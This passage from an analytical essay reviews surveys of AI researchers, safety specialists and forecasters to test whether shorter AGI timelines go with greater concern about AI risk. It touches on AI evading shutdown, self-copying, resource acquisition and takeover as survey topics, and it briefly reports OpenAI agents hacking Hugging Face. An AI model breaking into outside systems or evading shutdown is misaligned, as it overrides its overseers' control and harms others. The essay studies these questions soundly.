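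The analysis would have to allow for differences in how AI Impacts asked about dates. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 17 years. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 34 years. Someone in the second group might seem to have a long timeline just because of how the question was asked. Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Researchers put the 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people at 2116, almost 70 years after their 50% date for every task.

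The choice of statistical method adds further uncertainty. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the group's combined forecast date depends on judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

One comparison between groups in the 2023 data partly supports the popular assumption. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. But on a question about the overall effects of HLMI, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% wherever researchers had studied, and those who studied in Asia gave a higher median chance of an extremely good outcome (15%,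 compared with 10% elsewhere). Their earlier forecasts were therefore linked to greater hope at least as clearly as to greater fear. Researchers from different regions also differ in many other ways that could affect their views on AI.

The gap is much larger between these researchers and the participants in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. However, they had chosen to take part in a forecasting exercise, and Epoch AI describes views like theirs as fairly common in the AI safety community. People may join that community because they are worried and then adopt its forecasts.

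The 2023 answers are also getting old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* said in October 2025 that results from the group's 2024 survey were "coming soon." In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still citing 2047 as AI researchers' median date for HLMI. Expectations have since risen elsewhere. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than the panel had expected about nine months earlier.

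### "Too far away to be worth worrying about"

Field studied why AI experts disagree so much about existential risk. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. The 111 respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed and the average score within each of three job groups.

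| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
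| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

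In Field's survey, 42% thought AGI was too far away and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures add up to 119%, so if nearly everyone rated both statements, at least 19% must have agreed with both. These people wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously even though they didn't expect AGI soon. They may have had in mind catastrophes that AI could cause before it outperformed the best human scientists, which was Field's threshold for AGI, or they may have thought that specialists should worry about a distant danger even if nobody else needs to.

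The safety researchers were the least likely to call AGI too far away, the most likely to think existing methods could produce it, and the most worried, but there were very few of them. Field's percentages for each career fit a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers, although one of his charts gives ten. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. In a group of seven, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would raise the average by 0.57 points. The gap between safety researchers and academics on "too far away" is 1.32 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.4. Most of the safety researchers also came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study, so they may have influenced each other's views.

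The pattern disappears when the safety researchers are excluded. People in industry were slightly less inclined than academics to call AGI too far away, but slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated. They also disagreed more strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time. Only 14 people were from industry, so these differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't indicate that the group with shorter timelines is more worried.

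Correlations across individual respondents support the popular assumption somewhat better. People who said AGI was too far away were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (*r* = 0.33) and less likely to think that technical researchers should be concerned about them (*r* = −0.24). These correlations account for about 11% and 6% of the variation in the two answers. Part of the first correlation comes from the difference between safety researchers and everyone else. A rough calculation from Field's averages suggests that it would be about 0.26 without the safety researchers.

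The first correlation may also come from the wording of the statement, which combines a forecast with a judgement about the danger. Forecasts do seem to play some part, because people who agreed with the statement were less likely to think existing methods could produce AGI (*r* = −0.31). But someone could believe that existing methods are enough and still think that building AGI with them might take decades.

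### Wanting AGI soon

Field found that respondents who *wanted* AGI sooner were more likely to think the risks overstated, and this was one of the strongest links in his data. Overall, 23% wanted developers to build more powerful and general systems as fast as possible, 28% wanted AGI soon but not that fast, 42% wanted it eventually but not soon, and 7% never wanted it. Three-quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon".

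Field describes two broad outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think the risks are overstated and that anyone could turn off a misbehaving system. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives of its own. Field lists a "preference for shorter AGI timelines" among the features of the controllable-tool outlook, which is easy to misread as a prediction that AGI will arrive soon.

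The correlation between wanting AGI sooner and thinking it too far away to worry about was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. Field's finding about desired timelines is therefore almost no evidence of how people who *expect* AGI soon feel about the risks.

The question about desired timelines is a better measure of support for slowing down, because its answers range from "never", which endorses a permanent ban, to "as fast as possible", which rejects any delay. If distant forecasts made researchers comfortable with fast development, those who called AGI too far away should have been much keener to build it quickly. The correlation of 0.09 suggests they were barely keener. But with about 90 people answering, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3, so a modest link remains possible.

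The groups differed more in their beliefs about control. People who wanted AGI soon gave an average score of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who never wanted AGI gave it 1.8.

### Language-technology researchers before ChatGPT

An older survey found a stronger link, but between vaguer beliefs. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2022, of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. Its results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who had. The sample probably overrepresented Twitter users and Americans.

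The researchers split almost evenly over AGI, with 57% saying that recent work on large models was a significant step towards it and 58% saying that understanding its development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for their field. Just over a third (36%) found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents objected that the comparison was too extreme and said they would have agreed with a milder version.

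Among those who considered AGI a priority, 74% saw recent progress towards it, compared with 37% of the others. These figures imply that about 73% of people who saw progress considered AGI a priority, compared with about 36% of those who didn't. Treating both questions as yes-or-no gives a correlation of about 0.37, slightly higher than any of Field's correlations for "too far away". Michael and colleagues also report that all four views in this part of the survey were positively correlated. The fourth view, which 73% accepted, was that automation could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

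However, a researcher might see language models as an important step towards AGI and still expect it to take another century. Agreeing that AGI should be a research priority doesn't necessarily mean supporting safety measures either, because the statement covered AGI's benefits as well as its risks. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left respondents to define AGI as they thought best. Anyone who considered the whole idea confused had a reason to reject both statements, which would produce a correlation even if forecasts had no effect on priorities.

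Of all respondents, 23% thought a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was plausible but disagreed that AGI should be a priority. A nuclear-scale catastrophe seemed plausible to 46% of women and 53% of members of underrepresented minorities, both higher than in the full sample. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may trust society less to manage dangerous technology because existing technology has harmed them disproportionately. If so, their fears may come more from experience than from forecasts about AGI.

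### Familiarity with safety ideas

Field suggests instead that many researchers are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. He asked how well they knew several concepts from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being turned off. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people.

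Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought they could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field calls this kind of relationship strong, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation and is weaker than the correlation between thinking the risks are overstated and thinking AGI is too far away.

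Familiarity with safety concepts was barely correlated with agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. For the three concepts Field compared with this statement, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.09. Researchers could apparently believe that their profession should take the risks seriously without having read much about them.

Results from AI Impacts also suggest that familiarity with the subject is linked to somewhat greater concern. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 9% for human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of the first group and 34% of the second put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the 38%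 of all respondents who put it at 10% or more, because both could be true only if almost nobody who had thought about the subject a moderate amount gave an estimate that high. The medians are probably a better guide. AI Impacts notes that researchers who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as the full sample, so a typical estimate of 5% doesn't depend on knowing the safety literature.

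Neither survey can show that learning about AI safety makes researchers worry, since worry may equally lead them to read about it. Familiarity with the safety literature could also explain part of any link between forecasts and concern. To find out whether forecasts matter apart from familiarity, a survey would need to compare people who know the literature equally well but expect AGI at different times.

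In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of the AI researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Field, by contrast, thinks that sceptical researchers misunderstand AI safety.

A blog post, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, offers another explanation. It argues that most machine-learning researchers who do little about AGI assume things will turn out fine unless overwhelming evidence shows otherwise, even though they aren't confident that AGI is far off or certain to go well. The post relies on its author's impressions, but some of the AI Impacts results fit it. One central problem of AI safety is that an advanced system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% of researchers considered this problem very important or among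 the most important in the field, but researchers generally didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. For people who assume things will turn out fine, expecting AGI sooner might change little until something went visibly wrong.

Field also ran a small experiment to see whether reading about AI risk would change researchers' minds. Each person read one of four randomly chosen passages:

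- Stuart Russell's summary of the dangers of AI that pursues the wrong goals.
- An essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about the risks of several new technologies.
- An extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic scenario in the near future.
- A *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention AGI or existential risk and served as the comparison.

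Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the shift was similar whichever passage they had read. Field suggests that people may become defensive or find it hard to revise their views. Alternatively, the experiment may have been too small to reliably detect any but fairly large effects, since only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage.

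Aschenbrenner's passage comes closest to testing whether a shorter timeline increases concern, but reading it didn't significantly reduce agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about. Some readers rejected the reasoning behind such forecasts. One compared it to extrapolating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, until transistors are smaller than physics allows. The passage doesn't seem to have changed how soon readers expected AGI, so the experiment can't show whether a shorter timeline would have worried them more.

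## What surveys of people working on AI safety show

In a February 2026 survey of 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk. The relationship was weak, and with so few respondents it could be due to chance. The survey is also poor evidence about people outside the field, because people rarely join it unless they expect AGI fairly soon or think it very dangerous.

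### Forecasts and risk estimates at a 2026 summit

The Summit on Existential Security was a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Beforehand, the organisers asked attendees when they expected AGI, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, and where the field should put its resources. The published results cover only those who agreed to share their answers.

The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counted if machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers used them.

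| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

The correlation between arrival year and risk estimate was −0.25, so arrival year accounted for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the risk estimates was 24.2 percentage points, and it would still be about 23.4 points among people who gave the same year. The arrival years seem to have had a standard deviation of about four years. If so, attendees who expected AGI in 2030 gave risk estimates about 8 points higher, on average, than those who expected it in 2035.

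The 95% confidence interval for *r* runs from −0.48 to 0.01, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or close to zero. To calculate the interval, we converted −0.25 to Fisher's *z*, a scale on which chance errors follow a bell curve. This gives −0.255, with a standard error of 1/√(59 − 3), or 0.134. We then went 1.96 standard errors either way and converted back. If the true correlation were −0.25, a survey of this size would produce a statistically significant result slightly less than half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 123 people. The interval also treats the 59 people as a random sample of some larger group, which they were not.

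The wording of the questions probably weakened the correlation. The risk question covered every cause of catastrophe, and one respondent was thinking mostly of events such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Others disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose control. Another didn't count a loss of control if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. People who agreed about what AI would do could therefore give very different numbers.

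The definition of AGI caused a similar problem because it included physical work. One attendee would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. Half of all answers fell within five years of each other, so a disagreement about robots can easily move someone from the early half to the late half.

### Which risks deserve more resources

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into particular dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). For a takeover by misaligned AI, the average was −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The second group included at least half the respondents, since the median date was 2033.

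This split is the survey's clearest sign that forecasts are linked to priorities, but it concerns which kinds of safety work people prefer. Respondents most wanted to expand work on "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state. On that danger, 73% wanted more or much more effort, and the average rating was +0.78. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 may think researchers have time to solve the problem of misaligned AI, and so prefer to put additional money into a more neglected danger, without caring any less about safety.

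The question was also ambiguous, as one critic of the survey pointed out. Some respondents may have assumed every area could grow. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, so they had to give some areas negative scores to offset any increase in others. A negative score from someone in the second group doesn't mean they thought the existing work was a waste.

Respondents could also choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15%. The organisers didn't report these choices by timeline, so the survey can't show whether people who expect AGI soon favour laws over research. The list of risks also didn't include slowing AI down. One respondent wanted to add a slowdown, pause or moratorium as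 a category and give it "much more".

### Who joins the field

Nobody in the summit survey put the risk below 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in 2023 for an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. The latest date anyone gave for AGI was 2045, two years before those researchers' combined date for HLMI, though AGI and HLMI are defined differently. The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought existential risks deserved dedicated attention.

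A selection effect like this shifts the averages and can also hide a link that exists among people in general. Suppose there are 2,000 AI researchers, half of whom expect AGI soon. Suppose also that expecting AGI soon and thinking it very dangerous each make people more likely to take a job in AI safety, and that people who hold both beliefs are the most likely to take one.

| Belief | All researchers | Share who join the field | Number who join |
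|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon, high danger | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| AGI soon, low danger | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| AGI late, high danger | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| AGI late, low danger | 800 | 0.5% | 4 |

Among all researchers, 50% of those who expect AGI soon think the danger is high, compared with 20% of those who expect it late. Among those who join the AI safety field, the figures are 80% and 83%. The link disappears because people who expect AGI late rarely join unless they have another reason, usually a strong fear of AI. A survey of the field alone would therefore not show the link between forecasts and fear that exists among all researchers.

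Working in the field can have the opposite effect if newcomers gradually adopt both short timelines and high risk estimates from their colleagues. The summit survey can't show which effect is larger.

A commenter on the published results raised a related problem. People who worry about the harms of today's AI but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and they are unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk. Some of them still want strict rules, as Gary Marcus does. Leaving them out excludes many of the people whose views would count against the idea that support for safety depends on expecting AGI soon.

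Others objected that the summit represented only part of the safety field. One critic said the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a particular circle of organisations, and guessed that this circle accounted for about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Another listed five circles with different outlooks:

- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work;
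- campaigners for a pause;
- academic machine-learning researchers;
- people who study the social and political side of AI safety;
- Anthropic, whose outlook the critic described as more favourable to racing ahead.

An attendee replied that about half of these were decently represented. The second critic worried more about whether the summit had invited the strongest dissenters from each circle, and thought it mixed the views of real leaders with those of less influential people.

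The organisers accepted that the summit drew heavily on one circle, which they thought was to be expected at an event about existential risk. Another complaint was that attendees had received a reading list promoting work on AI-enabled human takeover and then, unsurprisingly, said this work deserved more resources. The organisers replied that attendees' own votes soon determined which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them, though the organisers didn't have full data on this. If the essays did influence answers, the score of +0.78 overstates what attendees would have said unprompted. The split over misaligned AI is harder to explain by the reading list, since people with short and long timelines were offered the same essays.

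### How a narrow range of answers shrinks a correlation

Even if people joined the field only because of their timelines, regardless of how dangerous they thought AGI was, the correlation between timelines and risk estimates would be weaker within the field than in the wider population. Suppose that on a chart of risk estimates against arrival years, the points slope gently downwards with a lot of scatter. If we keep only the points from 2030 to 2036, the slope and scatter stay the same, but risk estimates fall less over the shorter range of years, so arrival year accounts for less of their variation.

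Statisticians call this range restriction, and R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, a manual page for statistical software, gives a standard correction:

> R = (r × S/s) / √(1 − r² + r² × S²/s²)

Here *r* is the correlation in the selected group and *s* is the standard deviation of timelines in that group. *S* is the standard deviation of timelines in the wider group, and *R* is the estimated correlation there.

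Suppose timelines in some wider group are twice as spread out as at the summit, so *S*/*s* is 2. The numerator is then −0.25 × 2, or −0.5, and the denominator is the square root of 1 − 0.0625 + 0.25, or about 1.09. This gives an *R* of about −0.46, which would account for 21% of the variation in risk estimates instead of 6%. The uncertainty remains, however, because applying the correction to both ends of the confidence interval gives a range from −0.73 to 0.01.

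The formula is accurate if the relationship is a straight line, the scatter is the same at every date, and timelines alone determine who is in the group. The last condition clearly fails here, since people also join the field because they think AI is dangerous.

The straight line can't extend very far either. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the middle half of researchers' dates for full automation of tasks or occupations ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120, a range at least 15 times as wide as the five-year span at the summit. With a ratio of 15, the formula gives a correlation of −0.97, which would mean that researchers' forecasts almost completely determined their fears. The summit's line would also predict zero risk for anyone who expected AGI in about 2057 and negative risk for anyone who expected it later, so the true relationship must flatten out at later dates. The example of −0.46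 therefore suggests that the link could be considerably stronger outside the field, but it isn't an estimate of the link's strength among AI researchers.

### Similar forecasts, different fears

The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's review of 2025 predictions had similar views to the summit's attendees. Half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. Most came through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. About a quarter had no professional or academic experience in AI, and most of the rest had five years or less.

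The 2030 date is for a narrower achievement than HLMI in the surveys of AI researchers, so comparing it directly with the researchers' 2047 date would exaggerate the gap between the two groups. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the original question, which asked about machines that can do "every cognitive task" better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's review left out the word "cognitive" and took the definition to include robotics. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, which helped to run the survey, confirms the narrower definition.

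The totals show that some forecasters were concerned without having a short timeline. If everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter of the forecasters expected HLMI after 2030 and put the risk above 10%. They made up at least half of those with a later date. Between 25% and 50% of the whole group could have had both a short timeline and a risk estimate above 10%, so these figures can't show whether the people with the earliest dates were the most worried.

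The same forecasters expected AI progress to alarm the public more than it did. Their median prediction was that by the end of 2025, 2% of Americans would name advances in computers and technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was about 0.6%. Some who predicted more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to draw attention. Yet progress on most of the technical tests in the survey was close to the median forecast or faster. At least over one year, rapid progress did little to make AI a top national concern. This doesn't measure support for safety measures, because people can support them without ranking AI above the economy or immigration.

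National security professionals expect AGI at about the same time as the summit's attendees but seem less afraid of a catastrophe. In the Institute for Security and Technology's September 2026 survey, *AI and the future of national security*, the professionals' median date for AGI was 2032. Only 40% thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more. At the summit, everyone put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or higher.

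Part of this gap comes from differences in the questions. The summit's question covered all causes and included outcomes in which people lose control without dying. A third of the security professionals expected humans to lose control of AI irreversibly within ten years, which some summit attendees would have counted as permanent disempowerment. Even so, most of the professionals expected AGI within about a decade but gave mass deaths a low probability. Their work may make them more confident that governments can contain a dangerous technology, or they may differ because they never joined a field that selects for people who fear AI.

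### When almost everyone supports safety measures

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed safety specialists in April and May 2023. Unlike the surveys above, it asked them directly whether they supported specific measures, by having them rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports answers from 51 of the 92 experts invited, about half of whom worked at AI companies. The survey didn't ask when they expected AGI.

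On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice, and only 4.5% of all ratings were disagreements. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including checking models for dangerous abilities before release and letting outsiders audit them. The only practice without majority support was notifying other companies before deploying a powerful model.

With 51 respondents, 98% agreement means that all but one person agreed. If the survey had also asked about timelines, and 26 people had short ones and 25 had long ones, the correlation between having a short timeline and agreeing would be 0.14 if the one person who didn't agree had a long timeline, and −0.14 if that person had a short one. A single expert would therefore decide whether the survey appeared to support the popular assumption. For a practice with 85% agreement, the correlation could be as high as about 0.42, but only if everyone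 who didn't agree had a long timeline.

General wording probably contributed to the consensus. The GovAI team suspected that fewer people would have agreed if the statements had specified exactly how companies should carry out each practice. The statements also left out when companies should start. Some experts may have had the next year or two in mind, and others the period just before AGI. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could therefore endorse the same strict practice as someone who expected it in 2027, but expect companies to start it decades later. Their answers would not show any difference in how urgently they wanted action.

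The sample was also selective, since the team chose experts for their work on AGI safety and governance and probably favoured people it knew. *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues' summary of the results, lists Stuart Russell and Toby Ord among the participants. Both argue for preparing early without assuming that AGI is close.

The more demanding statements divided people somewhat more. About 16% disagreed that companies should avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing ones, the most disagreement for any practice. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.6 for pausing development after finding sufficiently dangerous abilities and 1.1 for registering large training runs with a government. Company staff supported pausing less than the others did (1.4 compared with 1.9), but the difference was not statistically significant. A survey testing whether timelines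 affect support would need more questions of this kind, with a specific start date, cost and penalty, to reveal differences among people who all favour safety in general.

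## Whether timelines explain forecasters' disagreement about AI risk

Forecasters who disagree greatly about the risk from AI often agree about when AI will match people at most mental work. They disagree about how soon after that AI could overpower humanity, whether its goals would lead it to do so, and whether people would stop it in time. Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments).

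In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

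### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of those results suspected that the superforecasters hadn't heard the best arguments for worrying. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested this with 22 people in April and May 2023. (A version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.) The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

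For eight weeks, the participants read, argued on a private forum and held paired video calls in which each person summarised the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, both sides could describe each other's main arguments well, but they still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

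Six concerned participants lowered their risk estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the stronger response to AI risk from governments and the public after GPT-4 was released that spring. High risk estimates are usually thought to lead to support for safety measures, but for these three, other people's support led to lower risk estimates. Someone who wants strict rules and expects governments to pass them could therefore look unconcerned in a survey that asked only about risk.

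The organisers picked the two groups for their opposite views, so the study can show what people with such views disagree about, but not how common either view is or how strongly timelines and risk estimates correlate among forecasters in general.

### Which early evidence would change minds

The participants' main task was to find questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their risk estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their risk estimate if the answer was "yes". The organisers then calculated each person's risk estimate after a "no", since the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the person's current estimate.

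The question that most reduced the disagreement between the sides was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The table shows the forecasts of a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the study's pseudonyms.

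| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk estimate after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To find the gap the forecasters should expect, Rosenberg and colleagues first combine the forecasters' two probabilities of a "yes". They convert these to odds (0.176 and 0.460) and take the square root of their product, which gives odds of 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. For the official score, they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On that scale the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement, which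 they express as 1.22 of the 22.7 points.

Blake and Yael had the median score among the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The answer would reduce disagreement more for some other pairs, and would remove about 23% of it between Flint, a sceptic, and Riley, a concerned participant. Only a "no" would bring Blake and Yael closer, by reassuring Yael a little. A "yes" would widen their disagreement, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more worried at all.

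A "no" can't come before the deadline of 31 December 2030. A "yes" requires credible evidence that an evaluator has found all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation. OpenAI's agents showed that AI can break into outside systems when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but that alone doesn't establish that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown. Evaluators might also disagree about what counts as evading shutdown, for example if an AI rented servers from several cloud companies so that some copies survived when one company shut it down.

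Another question asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned group did, at 20% compared with 10%. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, so they did not expect such a result to make them more worried. People spent about ten minutes on these forecasts, but the results fit a wider pattern. The groups also gave similar chances that AI would be able to write 10,000 lines of code reliably and without bugs before 2030, at 70% for the sceptics and 65% for the concerned group.

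The two groups did differ sharply on one economic forecast, the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. But if such growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would raise their risk estimate, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some of those who would lower it reasoned that such fast growth would mean people had found a way to control very powerful AI.

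Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their risk estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such changes of mind as a sign that good new evidence had appeared. Even so, a person's risk estimate may depend heavily on whose judgement they trust, which few surveys of timelines measure.

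Conditional forecasts like these can change easily. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The concerned participants' median risk estimate if the answer was "yes" was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. Participants also considered each event separately, so we don't know how they would react to several surprises at once.

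### What the two sides expected in the long run

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If AI can cause an existential catastrophe only once it is that powerful, dividing each group's final risk estimate by its probability of powerful AI gives the risk if such AI arrives. That risk is about 0.13% for sceptics and 23% for the concerned. The concerned group's estimate is roughly 170 times the sceptics' with or without this adjustment, so doubts about whether powerful AI will arrive by 2100 explain none of the gap. The exact year could still matter, because AI that arrives earlier has more time to cause a catastrophe before 2100.

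The two sides gave very different dates for a later milestone, when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The dates depend partly on how capable participants expected AI to become and partly on whether they expected people to keep control of AI or hand it over. Some participants didn't regard the outcome as necessarily bad.

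Sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. AI might keep failing at many uncommon but important tasks, as self-driving cars have, and it would need physical as well as mental abilities to accumulate power. People might also choose not to use the AI they had built, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

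They also disagreed about the goals AI would have. Concerned participants expected AI to seek resources and prevent interference whatever its final goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Sceptics replied that very few of the possible goals would require killing everyone, and that a theoretical argument can show that a danger is possible without showing that it is likely. The forecasts reflect this dispute, since the groups were much closer when the danger came from human goals. For AI deliberately causing human extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For people deliberately using AI to cause it, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17.

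The sceptics and the concerned participants also disagreed about how society would respond. Many sceptics expected the dangers to become visible early and people to react strongly, but their forecasts of regulation were less consistent. In quick forecasts, the median sceptic gave a 10% chance that the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the median concerned participant gave 80%. But after spending longer on whether the government would adopt at least five of 12 proposed AI policies, the sceptics were more hopeful, giving a 50% chance compared with the concerned group's 36%. The sceptics may have been counting more on a reaction to visible harm than on early regulation.

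Timing explains more of the disagreement about a broader set of harms. The organisers asked forecasters for the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or reduce average well-being below 4 out of 10.

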